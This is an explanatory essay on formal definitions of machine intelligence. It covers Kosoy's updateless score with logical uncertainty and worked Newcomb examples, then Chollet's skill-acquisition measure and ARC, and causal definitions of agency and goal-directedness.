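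N may be wrong, so the agent also needs hypotheses that depart from it. If N only specifies which changes are permitted, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* takes the universal prior and discards every hypothesis that breaks N's rules during the first t steps. This leaves the beliefs an observer would have after watching the universe obey N for t steps. A surviving hypothesis can still break the rules at step t + 1. Kosoy calls the result a quasi-Solomonoff distribution, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior.

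The 2014 version replaces this sharp cutoff with a gradual one. A hypothesis H, which is a program that computes each state of the universe from the earlier ones, has the weight

QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

L(H) is the length of H in bits, and t(H) is the number of steps for which H agrees with N. The confidence time t is roughly how long the creator expects N to hold. If the cutoff is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean t, the second factor is the probability that H still agrees with N at the cutoff.

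For example, a 20-bit hypothesis might agree with N for 10 steps, and an 18-bit one for only 1 step. Based on length alone, the shorter one would have four times the weight. The table gives their weights in units of 2^(−20).

| Confidence time t | 20 bits, agrees for 10 steps | 18 bits, agrees for 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.040 |

With t = 10, the longer hypothesis outweighs the shorter one by about 0.63 to 0.38. The shorter one has more weight if t is below about 3.8. Under the 2013 rule with a cutoff at 10 steps, the shorter one would have no weight.

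A commenter on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* objected that this prior could stop an agent from discovering new physics. If N describes particles with definite positions, quantum mechanics seems to contradict N immediately, since it describes the universe with a different kind of mathematical object. Kosoy replied that a hypothesis only has to describe the universe in N's vocabulary. It can calculate with quantum mechanics internally and then translate the results into positions. Such a hypothesis agrees with N for a long time, because quantum mechanics predicts that a computer will behave like an ordinary computer. The translation rules count towards the hypothesis's length. This also rules out a trick that worried the commenter, fitting all the evidence to a trivial "universe" with an enormous translation table.

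A hypothesis must also specify the agent's location, which adds to its length. Some cosmologies contain vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form briefly through random fluctuations. Specifying the location of any one of them takes a very long description, so Kosoy argues that a highly intelligent agent would not conclude that it was a Boltzmann brain, even if most brains were.

### What a program reveals about its creator

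With this prior, the simplest score is the expected utility given that the machine contains the program. This is how evidential decision theory would value the creator's choice. The score goes wrong when the program's presence is evidence about the kind of world it is in.

Suppose that half of all creators are careful and live in safe worlds, where utility is normally 0.9. The other half are careless and live in dangerous worlds, where it is normally 0.2. Nine out of ten careful creators install program P and the rest install Q, while careless creators do the reverse. P has no effect on utility, and Q raises it by 0.1 in either world.

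| | Utility in a safe world | Utility in a dangerous world | Score if we condition on the program | Score if we intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 |

Conditioning scores P far above Q, although Q is better in both worlds. The 0.83 is the right estimate of how well things are going around a robot that runs P, but most of it comes from the creator's surroundings. A programmer who replaced Q with P because of these scores would lose 0.1 without making her world any safer.

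The last column uses causal decision theory. The history of the world runs as usual until installation, when something from outside overwrites the machine's memory with the program we want to score. Kosoy calls this a "divine intervention". It breaks the link between the program and the type of creator, so both programs face safe and dangerous worlds equally often, and Q scores higher by exactly the 0.1 that it adds.

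### Newcomb's problem

Intervening goes wrong when something in the world depends on the creator's decision without being an effect of the installed program. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box, which always contains a small prize. The closed box contains a large prize if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both yields more than taking the closed one alone, whatever the closed box contains, yet players who take only the closed box almost always leave with more.

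In Kosoy's version, the player is a robot, and the predictor fills the boxes before the robot receives its program. Suppose the small prize is worth 0.1 and the large one 0.9, the predictor is never wrong, and half of all programmers would install a "one-boxer", which takes only the closed box. The others would install a "two-boxer", which takes both. The closed box is then full in half of the worlds. Overwriting the robot's memory afterwards does not change the box's contents, so this intervention gives the one-boxer a score of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the two-boxer 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The two-boxer leads by 0.1 whatever the proportion of full boxes. But if all programmers relied on this score, they would all install two-boxers, the predictor would expect this, and every robot would earn 0.1 instead of the 0.9 it would earn if they all installed one-boxers.

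If the predictor reads the program's code after it is in place and only then fills the boxes, the intervention also changes what the predictor reads, so the one-boxer scores 0.9 and the two-boxer 0.1. The problem arises only when the predictor predicts the creator's behavior, or when the same decision has other consequences, such as the programmer installing the same code on a second computer.

Someone who thinks Newcomb's problem rewards irrational players could keep the intervening score and call the two-boxer the more intelligent program, even though it wins less money. Kosoy takes the opposite view. If the score is meant to guide the creator's choice, a creator who follows it should not predictably end up with less.

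### Reasoning about a choice that the world has already settled

The remaining option is to value the creator's choice as UDT does, by what logically follows if the creator produces a given program. This would hold the safety of the world fixed in the first example and let the prediction vary in Newcomb's problem. But a complete deterministic hypothesis H already implies which program the creator installs. If H implies that the creator installs a two-boxer, then "the creator installs a one-boxer" is false under H, and anything follows logically from a false statement. The agent that knew it would take the $10 had the same difficulty in valuing the $5.

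Kosoy avoids it by using a reasoner who has not yet worked out everything that H implies. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* gives the example of a robot that has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime number. Arithmetic determines the answer, but the robot cannot calculate it in time. It can still work out that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and it has no reason to favor any of them.

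Kosoy quantifies this uncertainty with a method she credits to Benja Fallenstein. The method uses a formal system F (a set of axioms and rules for proofs) and a number D, the depth of analysis. It tosses a fair coin for every statement in F and marks the statement true if the coin lands heads. If the results contain a contradiction that has a proof of length D or less, it tosses all the coins again. A statement's probability at depth D is the chance that it is marked true in the first set of tosses without such a contradiction. A statement with a short proof has probability 1, and one with a short refutation has probability 0. Statements too long to appear in any proof of length D keep their initial probability of one half.

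In Newcomb's problem, let A be the statement that H installs a one-boxer and B the statement that the closed box is full. The coins allow four combinations of truth values. Suppose the predictor's method is simple enough that short proofs show that B is true exactly when A is. These proofs rule out two combinations and leave "both true" and "both false". A still has probability one half, but if A is true, the box is certainly full.

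A much longer proof that follows the programmer's life step by step might show that A is false. Only "both false" would then remain, and the probability of a full box given A would be 0/0. Kosoy therefore calculates the value of A at the greatest depth of analysis at which A still has a positive probability.

To calculate expected utility, Kosoy writes the utility in binary and finds the probability that each digit is 1. If the analysis has shown only that the first digit after the point is 1, the expected utility is 0.5 plus half of the remaining 0.5, or 0.75. Weighting each possible value by its probability and adding up the results would not work, because a statement such as "utility is exactly 0.7316" may be too long for the analysis to reach. Each such statement would have a probability of one half, so the total would be infinite.

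### The updateless score

The complete score of a program q is

I(q) = Σ QS(H) × E(utility in H, given that H installs q), summed over every hypothesis H.

The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and each expectation uses the greatest depth at which F has not ruled out that H installs q. The weights do not depend on q, so a program does not score higher just because it is common in good worlds. But within each hypothesis, anything that follows from the creator's decision, including earlier predictions, can vary with it.

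| Way of valuing the choice | P | Q | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the program | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Intervene | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Updateless | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the first example, the bottom row assumes that a short analysis of H shows whether the world is safe before a longer one shows which program the creator installs. If both facts take equally long to work out, the analysis stops while both are still unknown. P would then count as evidence of safety under logical probabilities that reflect the connection between careful creators and P, and the scores would return to 0.83 and 0.37. The device works if everything that should stay fixed is easier to deduce than the program and everything that should vary follows easily from the program, but nothing in the definition guarantees this.

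The score also treats the program that H actually installs differently from the others. F never refutes the true statement that H installs this program, so the analysis of this program can continue without limit. For any other program, the analysis stops just before F refutes the statement that H installs it, at a depth that may vary by program. One commenter asked whether stopping there has desirable properties in general. Kosoy did not offer a general theorem, but answered that it gives the right values in simple examples, such as a choice between two fixed amounts, where the proof that a choice leads to its amount is short and the proof of what the agent will choose is long.

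Kosoy's first attempt, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, used running time instead of proof length. It compared two predictors of utility that were both given the physics of the universe and T steps in which to calculate. Only one was also given the program the creator installed. With very little time, neither predictor can use its information. With plenty of time, the predictor that wasn't given the program can deduce it, so the extra information adds nothing. That information makes the most difference at some running time in between, and Kosoy evaluated programs there. But she doubted that the resulting figures were comparable between programs. She could define only a best program, meaning one that is the best choice given that the universe is the sort that produces it. She had no proof that such a program exists and no settled way to score the rest, whereas the 2014 formula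 gives a number to every program.

### What kind of program scores well

AIXI has an explicit description, but Kosoy doesn't expect the program with the highest updateless score to have a simple one, because that program has to weigh the time and side effects of its own calculations, which depend on the hardware. The score is also uncomputable, like the Legg-Hutter score. Kosoy had already described this as a drawback of such definitions in 2013. She argued that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources, so a definition that fits people should make intelligence measurable with limited resources.

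She also raised what she called the degeneracy problem, which is that a trivial program is optimal for some utility functions. For example, if utility is 1 for as long as the robot stays still, a program that does nothing gets the maximum score. One variant of the 2014 definition addresses this by attaching a data store to the machine. N does not specify the store's contents, and the utility function is whatever formula the store contains at the start. To score well, a program has to read an unfamiliar goal and pursue it, so the idle program succeeds only when idleness happens to satisfy that formula. The agent also has no reward signal to seize. The result still depends on how the prior distributes weight among possible goals.

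### Whether the logical probabilities settle down

As the depth of analysis increases, the probability of a statement that F can prove or refute eventually stays at 1 or 0. What happens to statements that F can never decide is less clear. In the discussion of the 2014 post, one commenter argued that their probabilities never settle. If X is an undecidable statement with a probability of one half, and Y is a statement that has not yet appeared in any contradiction, then "Y", "Y implies X" and "not X" cannot all be true. A quarter of the coin results in which X is false make both "Y" and "Y implies X" true, so they must be removed. This leaves 3/8 of the original results with X false, down from 1/2, and the probability of X rises to (1/2)/(7/8), or about 0.57. Because there are always new statements to use as Y, jumps of this size could continue forever.

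Kosoy replied that each of these contradictions has a counterpart. "Y", "Y implies not X" and "X" cannot all be true either, and removing those results brings the probability back to one half. If X is a new symbol that no axiom mentions, the two contradictions are about equally long and enter the analysis at about the same depth, so the probability should stay close to one half throughout. Her reply weakens the argument considerably, but neither of them had a proof.

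The dispute matters little for the score when the utility function is computable. The analysis of a program that H does not install stops at a finite depth, so it needs no limit. For the program that H does install, F can settle the digits one by one because the utility function is computable, as Kosoy pointed out. Kosoy's argument does not cover a utility function that depends on an undecidable question.

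Probabilities can also be constructed so that they are certain to converge. Another commenter suggested going through the statements in order of length and tossing a coin for each. Whenever a contradiction turns up, the procedure reverses the latest statement involved. The early statements eventually stop changing, so every statement's probability has a limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later method for a reasoner that receives mathematical claims from its environment. If those claims eventually include everything provable in a theory, the reasoner's probabilities converge to a distribution over complete extensions of that theory.

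But probabilities can converge to the wrong values. Kosoy guessed that if F can prove each instance of a general statement, the probability of the general statement should approach 1 even if F cannot prove it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had already found a drawback to this at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the publication of their proof. A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes some finite check", such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π2 statement has the form "for every number there is another that passes a check", such as "however far you count, there is a later pair of primes that differ by 2". According to MIRI's summary, Sawin and Demski proved that if computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π1 statement and meet some plausible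 coherence conditions, the probabilities of some short, true Π2 statements must become arbitrarily low.

A creator whose utility function depends only on computable facts can ignore this result when comparing programs. The result is a bigger problem for an agent that has to form its own beliefs about mathematics, because some of its confident beliefs will be false however long it thinks.

*Logical Induction* instead treats the probability of a statement as the price of a note that pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process of deduction reveals new theorems each day, and efficient traders buy and sell the notes. Suppose a note on a very large prime ending in 7 costs 60 cents, although only about a quarter of such notes pay. A trader could make money by selling them, which would push the price down towards 25 cents long before anyone had calculated the digits. Kosoy's score could not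 simply adopt such prices, because its stopping rule needs a definite depth at which a false statement's probability becomes exactly 0, and the price of a false statement may only approach 0.

### Whether a formal system can vouch for itself

A consistent formal system F that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, meaning that everything it proves is true. This causes trouble when we use F to evaluate a program that also reasons in F. Suppose a robot carries out a plan only after proving in F that the plan is safe. If F is sound, then every plan the robot carries out is safe. But F cannot prove that it is sound, so an analysis in F cannot use this argument to justify trusting the robot.

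If H actually installs the robot's program, the analysis can follow everything the program does, so it doesn't need the argument. For any other program, the analysis may have to stop before it has followed enough. In the worst case, every digit of the program's utility is still a coin toss, and a program that would have earned 0.9 scores 0.5. Kosoy accepts that her definition still has the problem of self-trust, in the choice of F. F cannot prove its own soundness, so an agent may be unable to use the full strength of F in its own reasoning.

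The programmer could give the robot a weaker system, one that F can prove to be sound. But if the robot rewrites itself and must prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, the successor must use a still weaker system. A robot that starts at the fourth level from the bottom of a hierarchy of such systems can have a chain of only three successors, because the third uses the weakest system.

Kosoy returned to this in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, which assigns probability intervals to mathematical statements and allows a form of reasoning about its own reliability. The method also works for inconsistent sets of axioms, which is useful for a score like hers because assuming that H installs a program it does not install amounts to adding a false axiom. But in the next post, *Logical thermodynamics*, she noted a flaw. The probability of a statement should equal the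 probability that it and a second statement are both true, plus the probability that it is true and the second is false, and she saw no reason why her method should satisfy this rule. Suppose it gives 0.7 for the statement alone but only 0.4 and 0.2 for the two cases. Someone could sell the agent a bet on the statement for 0.7, buy bets on both cases from it for a total of 0.6, and gain 0.1 whatever the truth is.

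Coherent probabilities can include accurate beliefs about themselves, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a distribution that has them. If this distribution gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does so. The construction works by limiting how much information the underlying theory contains about the distribution, much like Kosoy's rule of stopping before F learns which program H installs. The post calls the method "technical and not fundamental". A program can only approximate the distribution, and the result does not show that an agent could safely approve its successors.

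### How much depends on N and t

The confidence time t affects what an agent can learn. An agent reasons with its hardware, so if it expects the hardware to depart from N at any moment, it has no reason to trust its conclusions. If t is large, it can use what it already knows to learn more. Kosoy conjectures that there is a critical value, t*, at which this becomes possible, and that scores change abruptly there. She does not prove that t* exists or give a method for calculating it.

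One commenter tested the weights with the hypothesis that the states of the universe are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. This hypothesis is extremely short, and it can agree with N for one step if N starts with the same number. Kosoy replied that a sufficiently large t suppresses all hypotheses that diverge from N early, even the simplest. That is correct, but t may have to be enormous, because a hypothesis that agrees with N for only one step loses a factor of only about t compared with one that agrees forever. For a realistic hypothesis to outweigh the counting hypothesis, t has to be about a million steps if the realistic one is 20 bits longer, and about 2^1000 if it is 1,000 bits longer.

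Such hypotheses have little effect on the ranking. The counting universe has no working computer after the first step, so every program has practically the same value there. If universes of this kind had 99.9% of the weight, a difference of 0.1 between two programs in the remaining universes would shrink to 0.0001 overall, but the better program would still score higher.

Making t very large penalizes the true hypothesis when N is slightly wrong. Suppose N assumes that the computer's memory never fails, but in the real universe it first fails at step 1,000. With t equal to a million, the true hypothesis gets about 1,000 times less weight than one in which the memory lasts forever. This is equivalent to making it 10 bits longer, which a modest amount of evidence can overcome. But if the real universe breaks N's rules at the first step, then t(H) is 0 and so is the weight of the true hypothesis.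 The prior then lacks a grain of truth, and no amount of evidence can correct the creator's mistake about the hardware.

N also has to allow for the machine's destruction. Otherwise, an agent that discovers it can die has no established way to apply its goals to what happens afterwards. It might, for example, conclude that a "ghost" of its computer will carry on and behave at random. Kosoy calls this a "weak anvil problem". The problem is weaker than AIXI's because hypotheses in which the machine breaks have some weight, but N determines whether the utility function assigns them sensible values. If N allows for destruction, the definition passes the test of alteration, since a damaged program's score depends only on what the damaged machine achieves.

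Finally, choosing N and t takes some evidence for granted. UDT takes none for granted, so Kosoy calls her score only "partially updated" and suggests keeping t as low as t* to limit the departure from UDT. The predictor that asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to agents that would have paid illustrates the difference. If we ignore the resources computation uses, the program with the highest updateless score pays, provided that it exists in both cases. Now suppose that on heads nobody ever built the agent, and the predictor gives the $10,000 to someone the agent cares about. With a simple N, every hypothesis with any weight contains the agent's machine at the start, so a world without the agent does not count and the program keeps its $100. Kosoy thought a different N might allow for the agent's absence, but a revision she published in March 2014 instead dropped t and evaluated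 utility over universes that need not obey N.

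## Separating an agent's intelligence from its creator's knowledge

Suppose two programmers each write a program to play the same game. It has 1,000 positions with two possible moves in each, one that earns a point and one that earns nothing. Each position comes up five times. The first programmer, who is brilliant and has worked out the rules, writes a lookup table that lists the right move for every position. The second, who is mediocre and doesn't know the rules, writes a short program that guesses when a position first comes up. After that, it repeats the last move made there if that move earned a point and switches if it didn't.

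The table earns all 5,000 points, or 1 as a share of the maximum. The learner gets about half of its 1,000 first guesses wrong and everything else right, so it averages 4,500 points, or 0.9. If someone redraws the right moves at random, the table's average drops to 0.5, while the learner's stays at 0.9. The table's lead in the original game therefore comes entirely from what its programmer knew. A definition of intelligence can count that knowledge, cancel it out by averaging over possible games, subtract it, or credit it to a larger system that includes the programmer.

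### Scoring one programmer's choice

Kosoy's updateless score evaluates a program as a choice made by its creator, given an innate model N of the machine. The more detailed N is, the more the score depends on who the creator was. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* notes that N can describe the programmer as well as the robot, in which case the score is literally the value of the programmer's decision.

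If the brilliant programmer's N includes the rules of the game, the table scores 1 and the learner 0.9, so the table is the better choice. The mediocre programmer's N leaves the rules open. If it gives every possible set of rules equal weight, the learner still scores 0.9, but the very same table scores only 0.5, because a table fixed in advance is right in half of the positions on average. (This again assumes that the rules are easier to deduce than the programmer's choice.)

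So two identical robots on the same bench can have different scores because different people programmed them. This is odd if intelligence is supposed to belong to the robot. Kosoy would answer that the score is for deciding what to program into a robot, and that the difference is correct for that purpose. Someone who installs a table without knowing the rules is making a bad decision, even if the table happens to be the right one. This is a good defence of the score as a guide for engineers, but it means the score doesn't measure a property of the program alone.

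### A creator drawn at random

Kosoy expected a simple N to be more convenient for theory. A simple N describes only the machine, such as its memory, its sensors and the rules it runs by. It doesn't specify the process that loads the program. In Kosoy's view, this allows a "purist" notion of intelligence that doesn't depend on the fine details of the creator.

Her March 2014 revision develops this idea and addresses a weakness of the earlier score. Under that score, an agent that discovered an early violation of N lost its grounds for trusting its own mind. This could happen if N described the agent as a human brain at the level of particle physics, but the agent found that it was actually a computer simulation that modeled the brain only down to the level of molecules.

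Kosoy's solution uses two universes. In the ideal universe, X, the machine always follows the rules in N, and nothing can damage it. The physical universe, Y, doesn't have to obey N or even contain the machine. The utility depends only on Y. The score of a program q is

I(q) = Σ P(T | N) × P(D) × E(U(Y), given that T installs q), summed over every pair of programs T and D.

Here T is a program that computes the ideal universe, including the process that loads the machine, and D is a program that computes the physical universe. P(D) is the ordinary universal prior, and P(T | N) is the same prior restricted to programs that obey N. U is a computable utility function with values from 0 to 1, and E is an expectation under logical uncertainty. In words, we randomly draw a process that could have programmed the machine, separately draw a physical universe, and ask how good that universe would be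 if the process had produced q.

The two universes are connected logically but never interact physically. If Y contains a programming process that works like T, then facts about what T produces imply facts about what runs in Y. The ideal machine is indestructible, but the robots in Y can break, so a program that leads them to crush themselves scores badly. Y can also be a world where nobody built the agent. If a predictor in that world pays $10,000 to someone the agent cares about, the money can therefore count toward the score, which was impossible in the earlier version with a simple N.

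The revision also handles false suppositions differently. The earlier score stopped the analysis before the formal system could refute "T installs q". Kosoy now allows contradictory proofs and weights them by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. Suppose a 10-bit proof shows that if T installs q, the first digit of the utility is 1, and a 12-bit proof shows that the digit is 0. With no other proofs, the probability of a 1 is 0.8. If the second proof took 30 bits, because showing that the premise was false required tracing T's whole computation, the probability of a 1 would be above 0.999999. Real proofs are much longer, but only the difference in length matters here. The direct consequences of a choice therefore outweigh the absurd ones, as long as the direct consequences have shorter proofs.

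Like the earlier score, the revised score has a version in which the program reads its utility function, u, from a data store attached to the machine. The formula is the same except that u replaces U. Until the program has read u, it cannot tell what its goal is or which other copies of itself in the physical universe share that goal, so Kosoy calls it a "proto-agent". This version averages over goals as well as creators.

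The drawback is that a utility function must now assign a value to every possible Y, whatever its physics, since N no longer provides the terms for describing Y. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. She fixes one way of decoding any universe into a grid of cells, applies the agent's utility function to the cells that obey the rules of the game, and assigns a separate value, such as zero, to the cells that break them. She argues that the choice of decoding matters little, because a universe that realises the game under another simple code also has a version that fits the chosen code, whose description is longer only by a short translation program.

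In the game with 1,000 positions, the two programmers are irrelevant if N is simple. If all sets of rules are equally likely in the physical universe, the learner scores 0.9 and the table scores 0.5. But the universal prior doesn't weight them all equally. If the original rules have weight w, the table scores 0.5 + 0.5w, assuming it does no better than chance under the others. It beats the learner when w exceeds 0.8. On a suitable reference machine, the original rules could have nearly all the weight.

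The brilliant programmer's knowledge can thus return through the prior, where it looks like a neutral assumption. The purist score does have the advantage that it uses the same prior for every program and anyone can inspect that prior, whereas people can rarely inspect what a programmer knew. But the score is still relative to some assumed knowledge. As with the earlier score, the differences between programs may also be tiny, because most pairs of T and D are unrelated and add almost the same amount to every program's score.

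Nobody can calculate such a score exactly, either. When a reader asked Kosoy to work through a later version of the formula for a device such as a 32-bit adder or a thermostat, she replied that this would be very complicated, because the universal prior is uncomputable and she wasn't sure anyone had found the correct definition of logical probability. She suggested a simplified version with a computable set of hypotheses might be feasible.

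### Subtracting what the creator put in

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) tries to remove the creator's contribution from an agent's intelligence score. Chollet argues that if an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every possible query, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The program only records the result of the engineer's thinking, as ink and paper record a proof.

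Learning from data does not solve the problem by itself. A program could store every situation it has seen and respond to a new one as it would to the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, but it would perform badly on anything very different from its data. Chollet concludes that developers can give a program skill through either prior knowledge or data, so a measure of intelligence has to control for both.

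Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. Machine learning researchers usually test generalisation on situations that are new to the system. Chollet also wants them to be new to the system's developer, and calls the ability to handle such situations *developer-aware generalisation*. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every line of play does not generalise in this sense, because its developer knew in advance which positions it could meet.

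In the formal version, a system trains on a task and then outputs a "skill program", which takes the test on its own. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. Chollet measures three quantities as fractions of the length of S:

- Priors (P) are the part of S that the initial system already supplies.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all training steps.
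- Generalisation difficulty (G) is the part of S that is still missing if we have both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

The system's intelligence is then

"On the Measure of Intelligence" defines an agent's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows. Its measure can be written as I = average over tasks of v × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E), where the sum covers every course of training C that leads to the required skill. Here v is the value placed on reaching that skill, p(C) is the probability of the training course, G is how far the agent must generalize beyond its training, P is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and E is the relevant experience it gains in training. Because P is in the denominator, an agent whose creator built in more of the knowledge a task requires scores lower than one that reaches the same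 skill with less, other things being equal.

Here p(C) is the probability of that course of training, and v combines the required skill level with the value we place on reaching it. A system that reaches the required skill half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

The shortest program that fits the training data can do badly on the test. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, where −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the test then contains the point −0.1 with the label "true", the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the short rule discards.

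Under this formula, the lookup table and the learner both score about zero in the original game, because memorising earns no credit, whether the programmer or the program does it. The right moves have no pattern, so S is about 1,000 bits long. The table supplies all of it, which makes P about 1 and G about 0. The learner starts with almost none of it, but has to see every position before it can play perfectly. By then, any program that fits the training data solves the game, so G is again about 0.

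An agent's intelligence can be separated from its creator's knowledge if the moves follow a hidden pattern that takes 100 bits to express and the test uses positions not seen in training. Suppose the mediocre programmer's learner now looks for patterns. The table below uses invented but consistent figures, with v equal to 1 and training that always succeeds.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
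|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow pattern learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The slow learner has to see much of the same information twice before learning it, so its experience is higher and its score lower. The table and the faster learner both have P + E equal to 1, because the 100 bits must come from either priors or experience. They differ in G, because its definition takes the initial system into account. If we calculated G from the training data alone, it would be the same for both, and so would their scores.

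The weakness of this approach is that it's hard to separate knowledge from the ability to learn. Chollet holds that innate strategies for learning are part of intelligence, and that we should control only for innate knowledge about the world. But he admits that the distinction is partly subjective. For example, the human ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as either. The formula doesn't make this distinction, since P includes anything in the initial system that helps to specify S. A programmer who writes an excellent learning algorithm may therefore lose some of the credit for it. In Chollet's defence, a general strategy provides only a little information about any particular task, whereas the table contains the complete answer. This defence is stronger when the tasks are varied and unfamiliar than when they are all of one kind.

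Chollet treats evolution much like a developer. He attributes people's innate knowledge to it, and counts their ability to handle situations that earlier humans never faced as developer-aware generalisation. He expects this innate knowledge to be modest, because natural selection adds information to DNA slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time.

Training is harder to classify. If we start measuring after a language model has trained on a large body of text, everything it learned there belongs to the initial system. If that includes the pattern in the game, the model scores zero, like the table. If we start measuring before training, the same knowledge counts as experience, and the model gets credit for acquiring it efficiently. Both starting points are defensible, and choosing one over the other can reverse which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

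P, E and G all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can compute them in general. Chollet also thinks that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He therefore designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that controls for the creator's knowledge without measuring it. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), and the test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. The original set had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private. The tasks use no language and assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, which Chollet takes to be innate in people, so neither evolution nor schooling should give humans an unfair advantage.

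A programmer can't write a lookup table for private tasks, but can still study the public ones and build a solver for puzzles of that type. Chollet describes this happening with human intelligence tests, starting in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY, whose developer had worked out the abstract form of the problems and coded the solution. Keeping tasks private therefore only partly controls for the programmer's knowledge. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved about three-quarters of a held-out set of ARC tasks after training on public ones, and the organisers have since released harder versions. The fraction of tasks solved still measures skill, so it doesn't show how much of a result comes from priors, from training data, or from the way the system handles something new.

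Chollet's formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, although he suggests that others could add them. It doesn't account for damage to the machine either, so it addresses only the problem of separating the machine's intelligence from its creator's knowledge.

### Counting the creator as part of the agent

One can also attribute the creator's share to a larger agent instead of removing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would have a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

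The main example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, a mouse that has learned of the change will switch to going left.

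Further experiments show the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which suggests that position was only a means of getting the cheese. It stops adapting altogether when its choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to what the others do.

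Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. A trained policy is generally not an agent once training has ended, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

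We can apply the test to the game by swapping the right and wrong moves in every position. The lookup table fails on its own because it keeps making the old moves. It passes when combined with its brilliant programmer, who would have written the opposite table. The learner passes without its programmer because it adapts after one visit to each position. This matches the intuition that the programmer deserves the credit for the table's success. The definition can help decide which system to score, but it gives a yes or no rather than a score, so a learner that needed a million visits to each position would also pass.

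*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the lack of degrees. It proposes measuring how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If we apply this measure to the game and hold the original rules fixed, the table scores 0.69 per move and the learner about 0.37. A table with every move wrong would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is just as unlikely by chance. The measure provides degrees, but it ignores where the policy came from, so the table gets the maximum score for its author's work.

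MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton's method requires someone to label each variable by hand, either as an ordinary event or as a "mechanism" that determines how events depend on one another. The choice of labels can determine whether a system counts as an agent. One commenter on the paper gives the example of a language model with fixed weights that acts in a simulated world. If someone lowers the simulation's gravity, the model may notice, reason about it and move differently. If we label the fixed weights as the mechanism, the model's policy hasn't changed, so it isn't an agent. If we label its reasoning within the task as the mechanism, the policy has changed, so it is an agent. The second reading seems more sensible for AI agents that adapt during a task, but the definition allows either.

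A comment on the forum summary of *Discovering Agents* raises a more basic objection. Most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and a thermostat combined with its past design process is not a thing in the ordinary sense. The commenter suggests a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist". This dispute is largely about terminology, but there is a real difficulty behind it. Education and evolution shaped the brilliant programmer who wrote the table, so one could keep enlarging the agent indefinitely.

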